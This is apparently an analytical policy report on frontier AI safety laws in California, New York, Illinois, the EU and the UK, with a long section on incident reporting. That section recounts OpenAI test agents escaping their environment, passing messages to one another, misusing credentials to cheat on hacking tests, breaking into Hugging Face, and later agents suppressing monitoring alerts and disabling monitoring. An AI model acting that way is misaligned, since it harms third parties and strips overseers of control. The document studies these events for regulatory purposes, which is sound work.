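The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which enacted them in March 2026. The amendments replaced the ban with duties modelled closely on SB 53, starting in January 2027. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 and higher fines for repeat violations, and it created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large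 developers.

Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical, apart from one big addition in Illinois, which requires large developers to have an independent audit. Advocates had wanted audits in the other two states too, but legislators dropped the requirement.

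Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes Illinois's whistleblower protections as stronger than California's, citing the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already contains all of these, so the gap between the two states is smaller than this comparison suggests. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

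The European Union's duties look stricter on paper. Article 55 of the AI Act sets the heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must mitigate the risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires a company to have a plan and follow it.

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Code was published in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

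Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework and assesses each model for four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sorts the risks into tiers and decides in advance which tiers it will accept. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

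| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework? | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Outside check | Company describes its own practice | Company describes its own practice | Independent audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Can a regulator restrict a model under this law? | No | No | No | Yes |

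The company still sets its own limits in Europe, but the Commission can demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies, up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules. But the European public may see less of a company's framework than Californians do.

A developer can use one document for several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's four risks as its categories and adopts the EU's term "systemic risk". It also has a section on "critical safety incidents", which is California's term. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as well as the three state laws, as signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks.

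### Holding a company to its own promises

The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that a company writes the standards it has to meet. Suppose one developer promises outside testers two weeks with every model before release, while a competitor promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate". If both give testers one week, only the first has broken its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

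OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, committed the company to assessing each new model for the four risks and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the company had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September.

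OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the framework's highest level. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit "specific regulatory requirements".

That reply is not enough on its own, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its practices, comply with its framework and, at release, summarise the assessments it made under it. A court might accept OpenAI's cyber rating as equivalent to a tier. It is harder to see what could replace the missing assessment of loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework, as the Midas Project points out, has no such category. The omission matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own models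 had broken out of a test environment.

An earlier dispute raised a different problem, that of a company interpreting its own rules. In February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cyber risk, without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had both written the rule and offered the reading that cleared it, whereas a company subject to a state agency's ambiguous rule has to worry about how the agency will read it.

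The Midas Project often criticizes OpenAI, but anyone can check the September complaint by comparing the framework with the reports on each model. The law is an improvement, because before SB 53 a company could ignore a voluntary safety promise without breaking any law on frontier AI. The consequences are still small, since only the attorney general can sue under the act and three violations would cost at most $3 million.

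When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, he relied on California's much older unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53's penalty section, by contrast, provides only for fines. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

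The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, California has had trouble verifying a developer's claims even with the power to demand documents.

### The defence of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose evidence that the state can use to decide what to require next. The paper describes the law as a first step and recommends that California develop better independent evaluation and make sure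 that it hears about serious incidents.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of required tests written in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots' answers and barely covered hundreds of agents working together.

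The Carnegie contributors aren't detached observers. Cuéllar, who co-led the report that inspired SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it was a good one in 2025, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. It is now a less convincing reason to stop at disclosure because, as they acknowledge, models have since found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Legislators now have some of the evidence they were waiting for, at least on cyberattacks.

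SB 53 gets mixed marks on the four questions of fit. It puts the duty on the right party, because a developer can test and contain its model. Its timing is better than in most AI laws, since the framework must cover internal use. Its effect on harm is unproven. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, and the act doesn't let the state stop a company from releasing a model the company knows to be dangerous.

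### California moves towards binding limits

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws mostly address whether auditors can be trusted, a problem that also arose with New York City's bias audits.

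That month Newsom also ordered state agencies to work on tougher rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Even OpenAI had asked the legislature in August to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

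| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | Company, under a duty of reasonable care | Company | State |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Required, and the state could order it |
| Limits on self-improving AI | None | None | State could impose a cap |

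Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that, under the proposals, California would license auditors, could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they can keep working with them. The proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

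A shutdown order would fit the threat model far better than a report does, if the developer runs the AI model on its own computers. It would come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights. Officials would also need to hear about an emergency quickly and understand it well enough to act, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

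The cap on self-improvement is harder to put into law. If it applied only when AI designs a successor "without human input", a company might escape it by having an employee approve each step. Another recommendation would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which might be a better trigger. An auditor can check that figure, though most of the same chips also do ordinary research.

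None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The federal order, the bills and the White House accord

The federal government has spent much of this time trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

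A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, but this normally takes an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and a court has to agree that it applies. KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws may face a challenge under the order. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a company that follows the federal rule then satisfies that part of SB 53.

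Members of Congress have produced several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors revised in November 2026, and a draft called the Great American AI Act. None had become law by early December. The midterm elections brought in members who want stricter rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections, though a federal standard has become more likely.

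Instead of a statute, the White House has a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If the companies do this, they will have outside auditors before California requires any. But companies face no fine for breaking a voluntary commitment, and California's legislature had already found when it passed SB 53 that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

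### One national rule or several state rules?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses a Senate proposal from Maria Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). He thinks a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Some states appear to apply similar reasoning to their own cities. California's act stops cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois has taken a similar power away from its local governments.

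The patchwork looks like a light burden at the moment, because three nearly identical laws let a company write one framework and reuse it. OpenAI has endorsed the arrangement as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national standard. But OpenAI benefits from matching laws that require little beyond what it already does, so its support is better evidence that the laws are easy to comply with than that they work.

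The argument for a national rule gets much stronger if California adopts its November proposals. A report filed with California places no burden on people in Texas, but a California shutdown order could cut off a model that a Texas hospital uses, and Texans don't vote for California's governor. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state disaster agency lacks.

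Supporters of state rules can reply that there is no federal law to replace them. The states have also learned from one another. Illinois, for example, added the audits that California and New York had left out. If those audits find broken promises that the other two states miss, Congress will have a reason to copy them. A national rule adopted in 2025 might have kept Illinois from trying them.

Much of the dispute is over whether a federal law would set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, so that states could add to it. Under a floor, companies would still face differences between states. A ceiling would remove those differences, but it would also remove Illinois's audits unless Congress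 required its own. That trade could be worthwhile if the federal law required real testing and gave someone the power to halt a dangerous model, but it would be a poor one if the law made the existing disclosure duties the most that any state could require.

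## Incident reporting and the model intrusions of 2026

A published safety framework describes how a company intends to prevent a disaster. Incident reporting is for when prevention fails or nearly fails and someone outside the company needs to know. California, New York and the EU have written reporting duties for frontier developers. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. California's legislators had worried about this kind of event, but their law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

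### What incident reports are for

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports of such incidents from the whole industry. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

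The purpose of that system is learning. It needs a wide definition of an incident, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. It also needs pilots to trust that they won't lose their licence for reporting.

A major purpose of incident reporting in cybersecurity is to warn others. If intruders enter one hospital's network through a software flaw, other hospitals need to know that day. The EU's NIS2 directive therefore requires essential companies to send an early warning within 24 hours, both for incidents that have caused severe disruption and for those that could. Public health has a stricter version. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

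Other cybersecurity rules aim to hold companies accountable. A company that loses its customers' data must usually tell them, and they can then change their passwords or sue. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of concluding that it is material. These rules need precise definitions, usually tied to actual harm, because a company can be punished for breaking them. The disclosures also need to reach people outside the government, such as customers and investors.

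Suppose a model under test tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it. Other developers could learn from a report of the attempt, but they would need an urgent warning only if they relied on similar controls that might fail. Nobody could claim damages, because the attempt caused no harm. A legislature that uses a single definition of an incident for learning, warning and compensation will probably achieve one of these aims and lose some of the others. In aviation, for example, pilots would report less if their reports could be used to fine them.

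### The rules side by side

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
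| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
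| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network incidents above a set size | Cyberspace authorities, and the police for critical infrastructure | 1 to 4 hours | In force since November 2025 |

California and New York also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to whichever authority can help, such as the police. For ordinary reports, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident.

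The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

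China's measures are part of ordinary cybersecurity law. The company whose network is affected must report the incident, whether or not AI was involved. The lowest level of reportable incident includes, for example, a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan.

The public sees very little under any of these rules. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law because they could contain information that threatens public safety. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary with the names removed, and New York will do the same from 2028. In California, members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

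California's rule therefore mixes purposes. Confidential reports are suited to learning from incidents, but a definition that mostly requires injuries is better suited to accountability, and a 15-day deadline is too long for reports to serve as warnings.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. Agents running on them found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although the company had enabled neither. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May. The people who later handled security didn't know how important it was.

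After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation, rebuilt the affected system and reported a flaw to the software's maker. It then resumed testing how well the models could hack, using some tasks that may have had no solution. By 8 July the agents were online again, looking for answers, and on 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents.

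Hugging Face noticed the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had informed law enforcement and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

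The public learned the details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, alongside an independent one by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. These reports gave other developers much of the information that a system for learning from incidents would provide, but they came five weeks late, and OpenAI published them by choice.

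Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. The attorney general counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing.

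### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies only to frontier models, so it would cover the model behind most of the attack only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether it passed that threshold. Even if it did, the event would also have to fit one of four descriptions.

**Stolen or altered weights.** A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents gained control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, and nobody was hurt.

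Gomez and colleagues quote a wider version of this clause, which also counts damage to property. That wording comes from the whistleblower part of SB 53, where it helps determine which employees the law protects, and the reporting part leaves property out. If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to empty bank accounts, the employees who work on preventing such thefts would have legal protection, but this clause wouldn't require the company to report the theft.

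**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the act's definition of catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known losses at Hugging Face are far below the act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but the loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's systems to look for answers, and a patient had come to harm because the records were unavailable, OpenAI would have had to report it, even though its mistakes would have been the same.

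**Deception of the developer.** This clause comes closest because it doesn't require an injury. It applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Some of the agents' actions, such as using credentials they had no right to, could count as deceptive. But they seem to have been trying mainly to cheat on a test, and they had little need to fool their overseers because OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running during those tests. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception. The hardest question is whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for the world,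 but the act sets no measure for a material increase in risk, and the developer judges first.

California's position was that the event fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A determined regulator could have argued instead that the deception clause applied.

A later discovery fits the clause better. Boone reports that, according to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This happened outside any test and affected the controls the clause is meant to protect. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but such reports are confidential, so the public can't find out.

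The narrow wording was deliberate. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment limiting some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes made the bill easier to pass and kept minor events out of the system, but they also removed the kind of report that could have come before an injury.

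### The same facts under the other laws

New York's law would have produced the same result because it uses California's definition. Its shorter deadline applies only to events that meet that definition.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act wouldn't have applied even if it had been fully in operation. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a research model trying to pass a hacking test isn't one.

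The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to covering the attack. They apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, which seems to exclude the internal model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that summer, also took part. According to OpenAI, agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

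It isn't clear that this was a serious incident under the AI Act alone. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure, and a lawyer would have to argue that copying the data seriously harmed property or broke a law protecting fundamental rights. The case is much easier to make under the Code of Practice, which names cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI signed the Code, so it arguably had to tell the AI Office about Sol's part by about 25 July. OpenAI didn't mention a report to any regulator in its August account, though it could have made one confidentially.

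In China, a company in Hugging Face's position would have had to report within hours if the damage was large enough. The "limited set" of datasets that Hugging Face described might well have been too small to trigger this duty. The developer of the attacking model would have had no separate duty as a developer and would have had to report only damage to its own network, if that was large enough. Under the measures, the authorities learn of attacks quickly, but the victim often knows least about the cause. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model.

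### When does a developer know?

OpenAI disclosed the event publicly two days after its security alert, sooner than California, New York or the Code would have required even if all three had covered it. A report about the signs in late May would have been more useful.

If those signs had been reportable and the 15-day reporting period had started then, California would have received a report by mid-June, almost a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services couldn't have stopped the tests, and it might not have understood the danger. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write the report, and a manager would have had to approve it. That could have alerted the people who handled the July outage without knowing about the problem. OpenAI admits that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

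A reporting duty that starts with "discovery" works poorly for large companies, where one team may see an event while another understands what it means. It can also reward a company for not looking for incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. If an automated monitor records an escape and no person reads the log, a company could argue that it has discovered nothing.

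New York's "reasonable belief" standard is somewhat better because staff can't avoid the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. But it still depends on facts the company has learned, so it doesn't cover a developer that never checked.

### Proposals to widen the definition

Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the governor should have accepted the earlier bill. The texts of the two bills support him on this point. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Such incidents could include a model acting without a user's request or a failure of a developer's controls. The July intrusion would have had a good chance of qualifying, provided the model was large and expensive enough for the bill to cover.

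Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local in reply that the governor had signed SB 53, also by Wiener, and that it was designed to be updated as threats changed. Her point is fair, but the legislature would have to widen the definition, because the agency that receives the reports can't.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI was referring to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

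The word "could" is an improvement on SB 53, because it allows for an attack that fails. The rest of the definition is narrow. It might miss the warning signs from May, because those early events happened inside OpenAI's own systems and involved no third party. The definition also requires a threat to confidential information, so it would seem to exclude an agent that took over a public website or knocked it offline without seeking any secrets.

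OpenAI used a wider test in September when it decided which organisations to notify. Duball reports that the test covered cases where models had bypassed a third party's security "or may have impaired the availability of an online service". Legislators could reasonably start from this test, since the company found it workable.

Some people suspect OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of another AI company, argues that large developers can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. This is a stronger objection to constant monitoring and expensive security than to reporting, because the cost of writing a report is small for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

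The November revision of the FRONTIER Act in Congress goes further than OpenAI's proposal by also covering near misses and events that a developer should have known about. The near-miss rule would probably cover the agents' unplanned internet access in May, which happened before any outsider was affected. The "should have known" rule would stop a developer from avoiding a report by leaving its logs unread. But a strange message among millions looks significant once investigators know what it led to, so a company that fears being blamed in hindsight may report every strange message.

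Several states want more than reports from developers. In September, 25 attorneys general urged Congress to set up government-led investigations that would have direct access to companies' records and publish their findings. The proposal resembles air crash investigations, in which an independent agency determines what went wrong. Iowa's attorney general also reported joining a coalition that demanded more transparency from OpenAI.

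California has so far had to use its general powers of investigation. The attorney general opened an inquiry in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Johnson reports that the state's November lawsuit alleges OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A duty to report each serious escape would have given the state at least a list of those escapes to start from.

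### Would a wider definition bury regulators in reports?

AI agents generate far more odd events than aircraft do. Suppose a developer runs a million test sessions a week and its monitoring software flags one in every thousand, producing 1,000 alerts. If five of them are real attempts to get around controls, an agency that received them all would have to read an average of 200 alerts to find each real one. The agency would also become a tempting target for spies, since the alerts would describe weaknesses in several companies' defences.

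A large volume of incident reports can be manageable. NASA's aviation safety system takes in roughly 100,000 a year, and specialists sort them. But a pilot who files a report has already decided that something is worth reporting, whereas an automated monitor has only detected a pattern. A sensible AI rule would have a person decide whether an alert is worth reporting.

The framework that Gomez and colleagues built is an attempt at this kind of sorting. It is meant to identify incidents that need international attention, and assessors work through eight criteria:

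1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Is the event excluded by existing law, as some military uses are?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Would containing it take international coordination?
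7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Assessors then escalate the incident, send an alert so that others can prepare, or discard it. A "yes" to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, assessors escalate an incident only if it has both caused severe harm and had effects across borders. Near misses normally lead to an alert.

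The researchers applied the framework to ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents led to an alert because outsiders could have exploited more than a million access tokens, although little harm had occurred. The researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

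The Hugging Face intrusion happened after the study, but it would be easy to classify. The developer lost control, so assessors would escalate it at the third step without waiting for an injury. The signs in May are harder to classify because an assessor might treat them as a loss of control or as a near miss, but either classification would have sent some information outside OpenAI.

The third question alone wouldn't prevent a flood of urgent escalations, since OpenAI by itself would have produced 80 or more if each of its incidents counted as a loss of control. The fourth question helps because regulators can treat incidents with a common cause as one case. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which requires banks to combine related computer failures. Grouping also helps regulators catch harms that look small individually. The chatbot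 Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but if regulators had assessed each image separately, they might have found nothing severe.

The study is a useful test of how such rules work, but it doesn't show how many reports a real agency would receive. Its sample was small, and the researchers applied their own framework using judgments that others might make differently. Two of the cases they escalated, the sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, didn't reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so their escalation depended on how the assessors added up several moderate harms.

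The researchers also excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. They reasoned that AI might have detected the danger but hadn't caused it. This exclusion fits the framework's purpose, but a state that wants warnings of violence would need a separate rule.

The fear of trivial reports is a good reason not to send every alert to a state agency, but a weak one for waiting until someone is hurt. A law could require an urgent report when a model reaches an outside system without permission or disables its developer's monitoring, and a monthly summary of lesser near misses, grouped by cause. Companies already do some of this sorting. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a pause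 would be a natural trigger for a report.

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to share them. Legal protection for honest reports would help, as it does in aviation. China's measures similarly allow lighter treatment for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. The protection shouldn't cover the harm itself, or a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by promptly reporting it.

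Some harms do not occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This did not happen on a single day, and half a million separate reports would be useless and invasive. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track their fraud losses and raise the alarm when the losses exceed a set level. A developer might then report a rise from 0.07% to 0.1%, or about 200,000 more people. Regulators would first need companies to measure the same thing. Anthropic has published figures on conversations that could undermine users' ability to think or act for themselves, but they can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's.

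## The UK's concern with frontier AI and the laws it passed instead

By December 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, but Britain, which hosted the first international summit on the subject, did not. Its governments responded to the fear of catastrophe by hiring scientists to test models with the developers' permission. The AI laws Parliament passed in those years covered sexual images, chatbots and automated decisions.

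### From Bletchley to a promised bill

In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. A smaller group of governments agreed with leading developers on testing models before release, and Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do the UK's share of the testing. He saw no need to rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand.

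In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party went further and promised binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won, and that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. Ministers later spoke of a bill in 2025, and then of one in the next parliamentary session, but none had appeared by autumn 2026.

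In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with questions of free speech. The new name suited a government that wanted to stay close to President Trump's administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

### Why the bill kept slipping

Ministers gave growth as their main reason. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said expert regulators should deal with most systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This policy is reasonable for a CV-screening tool, since Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. It does little about a model that could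 help with a pathogen, because that danger doesn't fall within any one regulator's field.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since used growth as an argument for regulation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) accepts that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but argues that people won't adopt systems they don't trust. The estimate assumes that AI raises productivity growth substantially, and nobody has measured how much a safety law would increase trust or reduce investment.

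*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were also holding back the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month, Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

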